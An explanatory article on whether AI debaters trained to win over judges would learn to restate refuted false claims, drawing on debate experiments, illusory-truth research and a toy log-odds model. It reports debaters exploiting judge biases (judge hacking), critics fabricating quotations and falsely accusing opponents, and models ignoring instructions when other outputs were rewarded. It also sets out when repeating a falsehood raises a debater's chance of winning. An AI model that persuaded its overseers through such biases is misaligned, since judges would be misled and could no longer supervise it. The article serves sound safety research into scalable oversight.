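# Would AI debaters trained to win over human judges learn to repeat false claims?

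## What would it mean for an AI debater to win by repeating a false claim?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot easily check. Two models argue, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Developers can use debates only to reach better answers, or they can train the models on the verdicts to get better at winning.

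Training a debater to win over human judges rewards whatever persuades them, true or not. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A debater that has to argue for a false claim might therefore learn to repeat it instead of defending it. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters with live human judges and then counted the false claims they repeated, so most of the answer has to come from argument and from related findings on length, persuasion and AI judges.

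### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the proposal. In its simplest version, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own chance of winning.

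"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to think of passports, because the debaters had an incentive to bring them up. If Alice had just repeated "Alaska", she would have left Bob's point unanswered, and in the ideal game she would lose.

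Irving and colleagues hope that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter. Their experiment could not test the claim in language, because the agents argued over pictures of handwritten digits by revealing one pixel per turn to an image classifier. The agents could not lie about a pixel, and they made no statements they could repeat. Their debates raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels.

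The proposal uses self-play, in which a model finds good strategies by debating copies of itself, much as Go programs improve by playing themselves. Self-play also keeps the two sides equally strong, which matters because a much stronger Alice might get away with lies that Bob cannot refute.

Irving and colleagues conceded that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Their defence is that the opponent has an incentive to expose the deception. Julian Michael (2024) gave much the same answer when a listener raised the worry during his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, and added that judges can enforce rules of good faith. This defence is reasonable against a new lie, but when a lie is repeated, the opponent has already refuted it. If hearing the claim again moves the judge back towards believing it, the refutation has less effect than the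 theory assumes.

### Who argues for what

In the 2018 design, neither agent has to lie, and both may even defend the same answer. Many later experiments dropped this feature. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave each debater one of two answers to a question about a short story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Only one answer was correct, so one debater always had to defend a false one. The debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech.

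Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also assigned sides. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about an unfamiliar technology and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers collected 507 judgements across their human experiments, and reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. They did not train the debaters, so the debaters could not learn new habits from the verdicts.

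The other common form of debate has a proposer, which produces a solution, and a critic, which comments on it. The judge then rules on the solution. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used this form for mathematics problems and rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected the solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let the critic agree or disagree, so both models could win or both could lose. Either model could repeat a false claim in this form, since the proposer might insist on a wrong answer and the critic might insist on an error that isn't there.

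Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using human experts who had to argue for the correct answer half of the time and for a wrong one the other half. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard practice of training models on people's ratings, which can teach a model to sound truthful without being so. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. A consultant can repeat itself without anyone objecting, so the comparison gives some idea of what an opponent adds.

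### How a verdict becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Kenton and colleagues polled their judge, a smaller language model, eight times on each debate. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, its author received a score of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because this kind of score applies to the whole speech, when a winning speech contains one good argument and one restated falsehood, training reinforces both.

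Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from comparisons instead. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, sampled two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate and played each one out to the end. A speech's reward *r* was the judge's average final confidence in that side. Ordinary DPO records only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the gap, and set the target probability of preferring speech 0 to speech 1 at

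P(0 over 1) = σ(γ·r₀ − γ·r₁),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ is a constant that they set to 7 for debate. Suppose that one speech restates a refuted claim and leaves the judge 70% confident on average, while the other offers a fresh quotation and leaves the judge at 50%. The target is then σ(1.4), or about 0.80 in favour of the restatement, and the training shifts the model's odds in that direction.

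Best-of-N is a substitute for training that takes less compute. The experimenter samples N speeches and keeps the one that scores highest. Khan and colleagues sampled up to sixteen and had a second model choose the most persuasive. The debater's weights never change, so it learns nothing. The method can show which speeches a judge would favour among those a model already produces, but not how thousands of rounds of reward would change the model.

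The judge in training is rarely a person. Human time is expensive, and Irving and colleagues suggested that a model trained to predict human verdicts could decide most debates. Arnesen and colleagues did something close to this when they finetuned GPT-4-Turbo on human judgements from earlier experiments. If people are susceptible to repetition but this proxy judge is not, training won't teach the debater to repeat itself. If only the proxy is susceptible, the debater would learn to repeat itself, but this might not persuade people. Winning by exploiting the errors of either kind of judge, instead of by being right, is called judge hacking.

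### What counts as repetition

In an invented debate about why a ferry sank, the debaters have the inquiry report and the judge does not. Debater A, who has to defend the false answer, opens by saying, "The ferry sank because it was overloaded. The report says that the upper deck was crowded." Debater B replies that people had gone up to look at the harbour lights, and that the report counts 212 people aboard a ferry licensed for 300. Debater A answers, "There were too many people aboard, and that is why the ferry went down." Debater B uses the fourth turn to point out that A has said nothing about the count of 212.

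Debater A's second speech is a paraphrase because it uses new words but adds no new evidence or reasoning. If A had copied its opening sentence, that would have been verbatim repetition. Arnesen and colleagues print a transcript in which a Llama-3-8B model, not yet finetuned for debate, repeats its first speech word for word as its second.

Debater A could also have quoted the line about the crowded deck again. The quotation is genuine, so a tool that checks quotations against the source will pass it both times, even though what A infers from it is false. In another transcript, a debater argues that a man wants a permanent marriage, and quotes him as needing a wife "for at least a year or two". The opponent objects that the line does not support this. The debater then quotes the line again and calls it a clear indication of long-term commitment.

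Restating after a rebuttal is defined by when the repetition happens, so it can take any of these forms. If A had said "overloaded" twice in its opening speech, the judge would have heard the claim twice before hearing anything against it. By the third turn, the judge has the passenger count, and A is asking the judge to believe the claim despite it. This case matters most for debate as a safety method, because rebuttal is supposed to stop false claims from winning.

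Debater B also repeats itself. It gives the count of 212 in both speeches, and rightly so, because A never answered it. A rule against all repetition would therefore penalize the honest debater too. Arnesen and colleagues list repetition and baseless claims as examples of a "cheap argumentative strategy", and observe that if such a strategy persuades equally well for true and false claims, rewarding it should not make judges more accurate.

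Winning by repetition is easy to confuse with several similar behaviours, most commonly winning by length. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic's speeches grow until it won on almost every problem. They attributed this to the judge's verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. The result shows that training will exploit a judge's preference for length, but it does not show that the critic was repeating itself, since a long speech can make each point once and a seven-word speech can simply restate a claim.

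A debater can also make several different false claims, such as that the captain was drunk, the hull was cracked, and the radio was broken. Each needs its own rebuttal, so together they use up more of the opponent's space than one restated claim would. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that, against a deliberately weakened judge, fabricated quotations and falsely accused the other side of misreading the problem. A remedy for repetition would do little to prevent this kind of invention.

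A debater may also repeat a claim because it malfunctions. Language models sometimes fall into a loop and produce the same few sentences until they reach their length limit. In the transcripts from Arnesen and colleagues, one debater repeats the same remarks about two characters' "first and second meeting" until the speech breaks off. Because the loop restates the debater's claim, a crude count would record it as persuasion by repetition. But the debater cannot have learned it from winning, because it had been finetuned on existing debates and not yet trained on any verdict. Any claim that training caused repetition needs a comparison with the model before that training.

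### What the worry requires

For a debater to learn to win by repeating a falsehood, four conditions have to hold together.

Judges must respond to the repetition, in the sense that hearing the claim again leaves them more inclined to accept it.

Repeating the claim must also work better than whatever else the debater could do with the same space. Suppose that after the passenger count, the judge gives A a 30% chance of being right. Restating the claim would raise this to 35%, while questioning how the report counted passengers would raise it to 45%. The benefit of repetition is A's chance of winning if it restates the claim minus its chance if it uses the alternative. Here that would probably be negative, even though repetition makes the judge more confident in A.

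*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) starts from the premise that training can reinforce a habit only if the model already shows it sometimes and the judge rewards it when it does. The paper is about AI judges of mathematics answers rather than debates.

Finally, the protocol must allow the repeated claim to reach the judge. Under a tight word limit, restating the claim might use up too many of A's words. A filter might merge the restatement with the original claim before the judge sees it, or the opponent might be able to ask a question that A has to answer.

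None of these conditions requires the model to know that the claim is false or to plan to mislead anyone. It is enough that speeches with restatements win more often and that training makes such speeches more frequent. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar with a different habit. They told some of their critics to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and objecting only to real flaws, and told others to make the strongest case against the solution. Both groups ended up with the same adversarial nitpicking, because it was rewarded. Conversely, models instructed to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, since correct solutions won more often. Models might well learn to ignore an instruction not to repeat refuted claims if repeating them were rewarded.

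## Does a human judge believe a claim more when a debater repeats it?

Psychologists have found many times since 1977 that people are more likely to believe a statement when it is repeated, which is called the illusory truth effect. But they have mostly tested this with lists of trivia, where nobody argues back. No published study seems to have varied how often a debater restates a claim while holding everything else fixed.

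### The illusory truth effect

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino ran the first experiment on whether repetition makes people believe a statement more. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, students rated sixty plausible statements on a seven-point scale from false to true. Some were false, such as "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials." Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the other forty were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the others hardly changed. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, point out that the rise did not depend on whether a statement was true.

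Most later experiments have two phases. Participants first read some statements during an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one is. After a gap, they rate the truth of both old and new statements. *Illusory implications* says this gap can range from minutes to weeks. The size of the effect is the difference between the average truth ratings of the old and new statements.

In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 of these studies and found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.53). *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, it estimated an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval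 0.30 to 0.44). That is about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale like the one Hassan and Barber used.

Knowing the truth does not reliably stop people from finding a false claim more believable when it is repeated. Fazio and colleagues (2015) mixed facts that most people know with obscure ones. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which re-analyses their second experiment, reports that 39 participants judged 176 statements, half of them true and half of them seen before. Fazio and colleagues found that people relied on how easy a statement was to read even when they knew enough to judge it. Repetition makes a statement easier to read, so it could make people more likely to believe "The fastest land animal is the leopard" even if they know that the cheetah is faster.

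A debate judge usually knows less than these participants did, and is more like someone rating obscure trivia. Psychologists choose obscure trivia because repetition increases belief more when people can't tell whether a statement is true.

Debaters don't argue about trivia, but the effect also appears with other material. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists rumours, opinions, moral judgements and product claims among the statements that show it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports it for claims that contradict a reader's own position. Ye and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.47 for opinions and marketing claims, though from only twelve results, and at 0.17 for news headlines. They suggest that people may read social media posts more warily than trivia. If so, debate judges might be wary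 too.

### Why a repeated claim feels truer

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. A statement is easier to read the second time, and people treat this ease as a sign that it is true. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which statements seemed truer, even without repetition, when they were in a legible font or when the speaker was easy to understand. Relying on fluency is often sensible, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But it misleads people when a claim is easier to read because they have recently read it.

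Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom propose in their referential theory that repeating a statement strengthens the connections in memory between its ideas. Each time people hear "the ferry sank because it was overloaded," for example, they connect the sinking more strongly with the overloading. They then judge the statement truer because its parts fit together in their memory. Hassan and Barber treat fluency as a result of this coherence, so the fluency and referential explanations are compatible.

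If either explanation is right, a debater should be able to reword a claim without losing the benefit of repeating it. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.36 for exact copies, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only 16 of their 366 results involved paraphrases. When Debater A in the ferry example switches from "overloaded" to "too many people aboard", the judge may well find the claim just as familiar.

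Repetition should also help the honest debater. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effect of repetition on true statements (0.46) and on false ones (0.33). If Debater A repeats the overloading claim and Debater B repeats the count of 212 passengers as often, the two effects should roughly cancel. Repetition gives Debater A an advantage only if A repeats its claim more often than B does, for example because B uses its words on something else.

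Judges might also learn to treat fluency as a sign that a claim is false. Ye and colleagues cite work in which participants learned to associate ease of processing with falsehood, and then found repeated statements less true. A judge who sees enough debates, and finds out afterwards who was right, could start to treat repetition as a warning sign. Most experiments on debate give judges too few cases to learn this.

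### What the second and third repetition add

The average of 0.37 comes from comparing statements that people had seen once before with statements they had never seen. Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed a statement several times before the test, so the average doesn't measure how much a debater gains by making a claim two or three times instead of once. That gain is the relevant one for a debate, because every claim has come up at least once by the time the judge gives a verdict.

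Hassan and Barber tested this directly. Their participants read trivia statements for four seconds each and rated how interesting they were. Some statements appeared once and others many times. A week later, the participants rated how true these statements and some new ones were, on a scale from 1 to 6. All the statements were true, though most people would not have known it.

| Times shown a week earlier | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
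|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Experiment 2 (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

In the first experiment, a single exposure raised the average rating by 0.51 points, and the next eight exposures together added 0.42. In the second, increasing exposures from nine to 27 added only 0.09 points. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line in both experiments, which means each repetition adds less than the one before.

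A debater who makes the same claim in all three rounds of a debate exposes the judge to it three times instead of once. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, truth ratings were 0.24 points (0.29 standard deviations) higher after three exposures than after one, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, it would be about half the gain from the first exposure.

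The timing is different in a debate, where the restatements and the verdict all come within minutes, but this probably does not weaken the effect much. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.46 when the test followed immediately and 0.25 when it came more than a week later, although they could not cleanly separate the delay from other differences between the studies. However, Hassan and Barber mention preliminary results from their laboratory suggesting that repetitions work better when spread out. If so, saying "overloaded" twice in one speech would raise the judge's belief less than saying it once in each of two speeches, with an opponent speaking in between.

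### When the judge is trying to be accurate

Unlike a judge, the participants in these experiments usually had no reason to care whether a statement was true when they first read it. This difference seems to matter most. Ye and colleagues estimated the later effect of repetition at 0.10 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.23) when people rated how true each statement was in the first phase. The estimate was 0.42 when people did something irrelevant instead, and 0.47 when they just read or listened.

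One possible reason is that judging a statement brings to mind whatever a person knows about it, so they rely less on how familiar it feels. Brashier and colleagues (2020) had participants act as fact-checkers during the first reading, which reduced the effect of repetition, at least when participants had the relevant knowledge. A debate judge often lacks that knowledge and has to rely on the opponent's evidence, so the protection may depend on whether Debater B has already produced the passenger count when Debater A makes its claim.

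Another possible reason is that people remember their first rating and stick to it. This would be less reassuring, because a judge who believed the false claim in A's opening speech would keep believing it. Ye and colleagues think some participants may do this while others rely on fluency, but they can't distinguish the two explanations with their data.

The benefit of judging a claim's truth early wears off after about two days. This hardly matters for a debate, where judges give their verdict within minutes, but it would matter if they read a long debate over several days, as they might for a difficult scientific question.

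Warning people has a weaker record. Jalbert and colleagues (2020) found that telling participants beforehand that some statements would be false reduced the repetition effect, but a warning just before the test did not. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) accordingly counts warnings among the measures that work. Across the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, however, warnings made no reliable difference at either point. The effect was 0.34 with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 without one, but the difference was not reliable once they accounted for other features of the studies. They suspect that a warning adds little when participants are already rating truth. Paying people to be accurate doesn't remove the effect either.

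To reduce the effect of repetition, a debate designer would therefore do better to ask the judge for a rating after each speech than to print a warning at the top of the page. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works in a debate, and early ratings might also make judges slower to change their minds after a good rebuttal.

### When the speaker obviously wants to win

Most of the trivia experiments don't attribute the statements to anyone, but a debater has an obvious motive, so a judge might discount everything it says. Hassan and Barber cite work in which the effect survived even when experimenters told participants that the source was unreliable. Ye and colleagues found the opposite in 16 results where participants had some cue to the source's reliability. Repeated statements seemed 0.73 standard deviations less true than new ones when the cue pointed to falsehood.

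This disagreement probably comes partly from differences in how informative the cue was and whether people still remembered it when they gave their ratings. One cue that Ye and colleagues describe was a rule that every statement in a female voice was false. A debate judge has no cue that informative. The judge may know that one debater is wrong but has to work out which, and both want to win. A general suspicion of debaters would lower the judge's confidence in both sides without removing the advantage of the one who repeats more.

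Repetition can make people suspicious. Koch and Zerback (2013) gave participants a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system, in which the statement that microcredit had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. According to Hassan and Barber, Koch and Zerback found two opposing effects in their statistical model. Repetition made the statement more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them. This suspicion led to reactance, a tendency to resist when one feels pushed, which made readers rate the statement as less believable.

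This experiment is the closest match in the psychological literature to a debater who keeps making the same point, since one speaker with an interest in the matter repeats the claim within one text. It doesn't settle which effect is larger in a debate. The experiment used only one statement, and the two effects come from a statistical model fitted to the answers. DiFonzo and colleagues also repeated claims inside a story, as rumours, and belief kept rising for up to nine repetitions, though each one added less. Readers of a rumour may not feel that anyone is trying to persuade them.

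Research on advertising gives a rough idea of when repetition might start to backfire. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which people's attitudes to a product improved for about ten exposures to an advertisement and then declined. Few debaters would repeat a claim that often, but repetition could backfire sooner in a debate if the judge has just heard an objection that the debater ignores. If Debater B has given the passenger count and A merely says "overloaded" again, the judge has good reason to think that A has no answer. A reasonable judge would then believe the claim less than before A repeated it, and B can help by pointing out that A has not answered the objection.

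### The closest experiment with debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks work on people judging a debate. They had language models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, giving an account of the facts, then an accusation, then a rebuttal.

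Each of the 369 participants read one debate without seeing the story, then chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit. They earned a 50-cent bonus if they were right. The debates were short (roughly 600 to 830 words, estimated from the minimum reading times), so when a debater repeated something, participants read it again within a minute or two.

Four of the 68 debates had no manipulation. In the other 64, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to use one of four techniques:

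| Technique | Shift towards the side using it (percentage points) | 95% interval | Does it restate a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | No; it adds a further reason with its own facts |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | Once, at the start of the rebuttal |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | Not by design |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | In one of the seven types |

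Across all four techniques, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single technique had a statistically significant effect, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence that any of them worked better than the others. With only 72 to 76 judges per technique, the experiment had little chance of detecting such a difference.

The techniques did not include repetition, although anchoring comes close. In an ordinary debate, the debater opened its rebuttal by rejecting the opponent's accusation. In the anchoring version, it first restated its own accusation and its reading of the evidence, then rejected the opponent's accusation. The model had instructions to keep answering the opponent and to avoid "irrational repetition". When anchoring, the debater also told the judge to measure everything else against its original point, so even a clear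 result would not have shown that restating the accusation caused it.

One of the seven fallacies, begging the question, is closer to bare repetition. The debater rewords its conclusion and presents it as a reason, as in "We know it was meant to mislead because it was a dishonest explanation." Liu and colleagues report no separate result for this fallacy. We can learn little about repetition from the verbosity version, because the extra words contained extra evidence.

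The way Liu and colleagues selected debates probably made the techniques look stronger than they would be in an ordinary debate. They showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates that had already swayed an AI judge. The figure is a poor estimate of the effect of an average anchored speech, but perhaps a better estimate of the effect a trained debater might have, since training also favours speeches that have moved a judge.

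The opponents also couldn't respond to the techniques, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's exactly as they were in the unmanipulated debate. No opponent could point out, for example, that the other side was repeating itself. The experiment therefore measured how judges respond to the techniques when nobody challenges them.

The raw verdicts also cast doubt on whether the techniques help both speakers equally. The first speaker won 70.8% of the time when neither side used a technique, 66.9% when the first speaker used one, and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The 8.6 points are half the gap between the last two figures. Compared with when neither side used a technique, the first speaker gained nothing visible from using one, while the second gained about 21 points. Only 72 people judged the debates without techniques, so the 70.8% is uncertain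 and chance may explain some of this pattern, but it would still be unwise to assume that each side gains 8.6 points.

If the pattern is real, it might matter for restating a claim after a rebuttal. The second speaker gave its last speech after the first speaker had attacked its accusation. A second speaker who used anchoring therefore went back to a claim the judge had just heard disputed, whereas a first speaker who used it went back to its claim before the opponent's rebuttal. This remains a guess, because Liu and colleagues do not report the anchoring verdicts separately for first and second speakers.

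Only about 30% of judges correctly said which side was using a biased style. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. This looks like the backlash that Koch and Zerback found, in which people resist a technique once they notice it. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. Neither spotting the biased side nor having experience judging debates made judges more accurate.

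Judges were right about 51% of the time with or without the techniques, as one would expect if a technique helps whichever side uses it. But accuracy that low also means that these judges had little idea who was guilty, and such judges are probably easier to sway than judges with good evidence.

### How large an effect to assume

To compare the trivia experiments with debates, their results have to become chances of winning. Suppose a judge finds the two debaters' main claims equally plausible and picks the one that feels truer. If these feelings vary independently in the usual bell-shaped way, raising one claim by *d* standard deviations changes its chance of winning from 50% to

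P(win) = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Making the claim three times instead of once was worth 0.29 standard deviations to Hassan and Barber's participants. That gives Φ(0.205), or about 58%, a gain of eight points.

This estimate is generous to the debater. Hassan and Barber averaged each person's ratings over eight or ten statements, and a judge's feeling about a single claim varies more than that. A real verdict depends on evidence as well as on how the claims feel. Most importantly, their participants were rating how interesting the statements were, whereas a judge is thinking about whether they are true. Judging truth from the start cuts the effect to about a quarter in Ye and colleagues' figures. If the same holds for later repetitions, the gain falls from eight points to about two.

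The true figure could also be below zero. Ye and colleagues' interval for people who judged truth from the start includes zero, and reactance could turn a small gain into a loss, especially if the opponent points out the repetition. At the high end, the anchoring result of 9.2 points comes from real debate judges, but it also includes the effects of the framing, the selection by AI judges and the opponent's silence.

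A debate designer could reasonably assume that the effect of repeating a claim in every round ranges from a small loss to a gain of ten percentage points in the debater's chance of winning. A two-point gain is a fair best guess for an attentive judge with no strong leaning. The upper end of the range is more suitable for testing whether a protocol is safe, particularly if the judges know little about the subject and the opponent is weak. The five-point gain assumed for A in the ferry example is within this range but probably too high, because the judge has already seen the passenger count.

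## When does repeating a false claim raise a debater's chance of winning?

Repeating a false claim helps a debater only if it persuades the judge more than the debater's best alternative would. A debater with nothing else to offer can therefore gain even if repetition only slightly strengthens the judge's belief, while one with a good argument to make might lower its chance of winning by repeating itself, even to a fairly susceptible judge. A small model, invented for illustration and not fitted to real debates, makes this comparison exact.

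### A judge who adds up arguments

Suppose the judge starts undecided and gives each argument a weight. The weights are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale. An argument worth 0.6 takes an undecided judge from 50% to about 65%. If the true side's arguments add up to *T* and the false side's to *F*, then

P(true side wins) = σ(*T* − *F*),

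where σ is again the logistic function. A weight measures how far an argument moves this particular judge, so a sound argument that the judge can't follow has a weight near zero.

A careful judge counts a claim of weight *w* once, however often the debater makes it. A judge who double counts also gives some weight to each restatement, so that a claim stated *n* times counts as

*w*(1 + *r*(*n* − 1)).

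Here *r* is the degree of double counting, from 0 if the judge ignores restatements to 1 if the judge treats each one as new evidence. Each repeat may also lower the debater's credibility by *c*, for example because the judge notices that the debater is dodging an objection.

One more repeat therefore adds *rw* − *c* to the debater's total. If the debater's best unused argument has weight *v*, using that instead would add *v*. Repeating the claim pays when

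*rw* − *c* > *v*.

A debater that repeats a claim should repeat its strongest one, because *rw* is largest for that claim. If it has run out of new arguments, *v* is zero, and almost any double counting by the judge is enough for repetition to raise its chance of winning, as long as the judge doesn't penalize the repetition.

### A worked example

In this example, each side has three slots, each with room for one point. The true side has points worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The false side has points worth 0.6, 0.3 and only 0.05. We assume for now that repeating a claim doesn't reduce a debater's credibility, so *c* = 0.

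If both sides use all their points, the true side's total is 1.3 and the false side's is 0.95. The difference of 0.35 gives the true side a 58.7% chance of winning.

Suppose the false side replaces its spare point, which adds 0.05, with a restatement of its best one. At *r* = 0.2, the restatement adds 0.12, and the true side's chance of winning falls by 1.7 percentage points to 57.0%. At *r* = 0.5, it adds 0.30, and the true side's chance falls by 6.2 points to 52.5%.

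The true side gains nothing by restating its best point. It would give up a point worth 0.3 for a repetition worth 0.12 at *r* = 0.2 and exactly 0.3 at *r* = 0.5. It should not repeat itself even when its opponent does. At *r* = 0.2, the true side wins 52.5% of the time if both sides restate their best point, and 57.0% if it sticks to its three points.

In this example, repetition helps the false side once *r* exceeds 0.083 (0.05 divided by 0.6) and the true side once *r* exceeds 0.5. Between those values, only the false side has a reason to repeat itself, even though the judge treats both sides' restatements the same.

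When *r* is low, a small loss of credibility would remove the incentive to repeat. At *r* = 0.2, repeating gives the false side an advantage of 0.07 in log-odds, so it should use its spare point instead if *c*, the judge's penalty for each repeat, is larger than that. At *r* = 0.5, the penalty would have to be more than 0.25.

### Why a judge might count a claim twice

Economists have studied double counting separately from psychologists' work on the illusory truth effect. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) proposes that people fail to account for repetition in the information they receive, which it calls persuasion bias. For example, someone who hears the same opinion from three friends may not realise that all three got it from one person. In the paper's model, a person's influence on a group therefore depends on how well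 connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of how people learn from one another, uses "correlation neglect" as another name for the same bias. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) defines a person with correlation neglect as someone who updates on each piece of evidence as if it were independent of the rest, which corresponds to *r* = 1 in the model above.

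In *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) tested the 2003 theory of persuasion bias in the laboratory. They put people in groups of four and gave each person a noisy private estimate of an unknown number. Over sixteen rounds, participants passed their current estimates along a fixed network that they could all see. Under persuasion bias, people average what they hear with what they already think, and ignore that the same private estimate keeps coming back in other people's numbers.

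This bias does no harm in a balanced network, where everybody talks and listens to the same number of people. Each person's information is heard equally often, so it gets the correct weight of 25%. In an unbalanced network, the theory predicts weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%. Brandts and colleagues found that groups moved towards equal weights in the balanced network and towards the predicted weights in the unbalanced one, and came close to the predictions after some practice.

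An earlier experiment by Corazzini and colleagues had instead found that the most influential people were those who listened to the most others. Brandts and colleagues ran new sessions with that experiment's unbalanced network, and their results again fitted persuasion bias. The disagreement is a reason not to assume that people always double count fully. But the balanced network is still a useful comparison for debate, because equal repetition by both debaters would also cancel out if each gave up an equally good argument to repeat a claim. In the worked example, repetition doesn't cancel out because the true side has to give up a better argument.

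### How much people double count

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) measured double counting among participants who knew exactly how the information overlapped. Participants guessed the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate guesses. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. One group of participants saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D.

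In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out the original estimates by undoing the averages, but simply averaging the four messages gives about 9.9, because A's high estimate is in all four. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

Enke and Zimmermann described each guess *b* with a naïveté parameter χ (the Greek letter chi):

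*b* = *s̄* + ⅜ χ (*s*₁ − *s̄*₋₁),

where *s̄* is the average of all four estimates, *s*₁ is A's estimate and *s̄*₋₁ is the average of the other three. At χ = 0 the person removes the overlap completely, and at χ = 1 the person ignores it. In the task above, the formula becomes 7.75 + 2.125χ, so the median guess of 9.1 corresponds to a χ of about 0.64.

The two groups' guesses differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, in the direction that double counting predicts. Seeing the overlapping messages raised χ by 0.38 on average. In the basic version of the experiment, the median participant had a χ of 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate ones, according to Enke and Zimmermann's appendix. Participants who saw the overlapping messages earned about €2.70 less than the others, almost half of average earnings above the fixed fee. Tripling the stakes didn't reduce double counting,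 and neither did practice over the ten tasks, though participants got no feedback to learn from.

Most participants either handled the overlap correctly or ignored it almost entirely, and those with better school grades and reasoning scores were more likely to handle it correctly. An average *r* of 0.5 might therefore mean that half the judges have an *r* of 0 and half an *r* of 1. In the worked example, a false side that restates its best point would then lose 1.2 percentage points with the careful judges and gain 13.6 with the others. The true side would win 52.4% of the time overall, almost the same as when every judge has an *r* of 0.5. A debater trained on the average verdict would have about as much reason to repeat itself in either case, even though repetition would not help it with half of the judges in the mixed group.

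The amount of information also mattered. When Enke and Zimmermann used two computers and two messages, double counting disappeared. When they kept the two computers but sent participants four overlapping messages, χ rose by 0.34, even though the arithmetic was the same. People could do the arithmetic but often didn't notice that they needed to. In another version, participants alternated between overlapping and separate messages, and had to pay attention to which kind they were getting. This lowered χ by 0.25 on average, and the median fell almost to zero.

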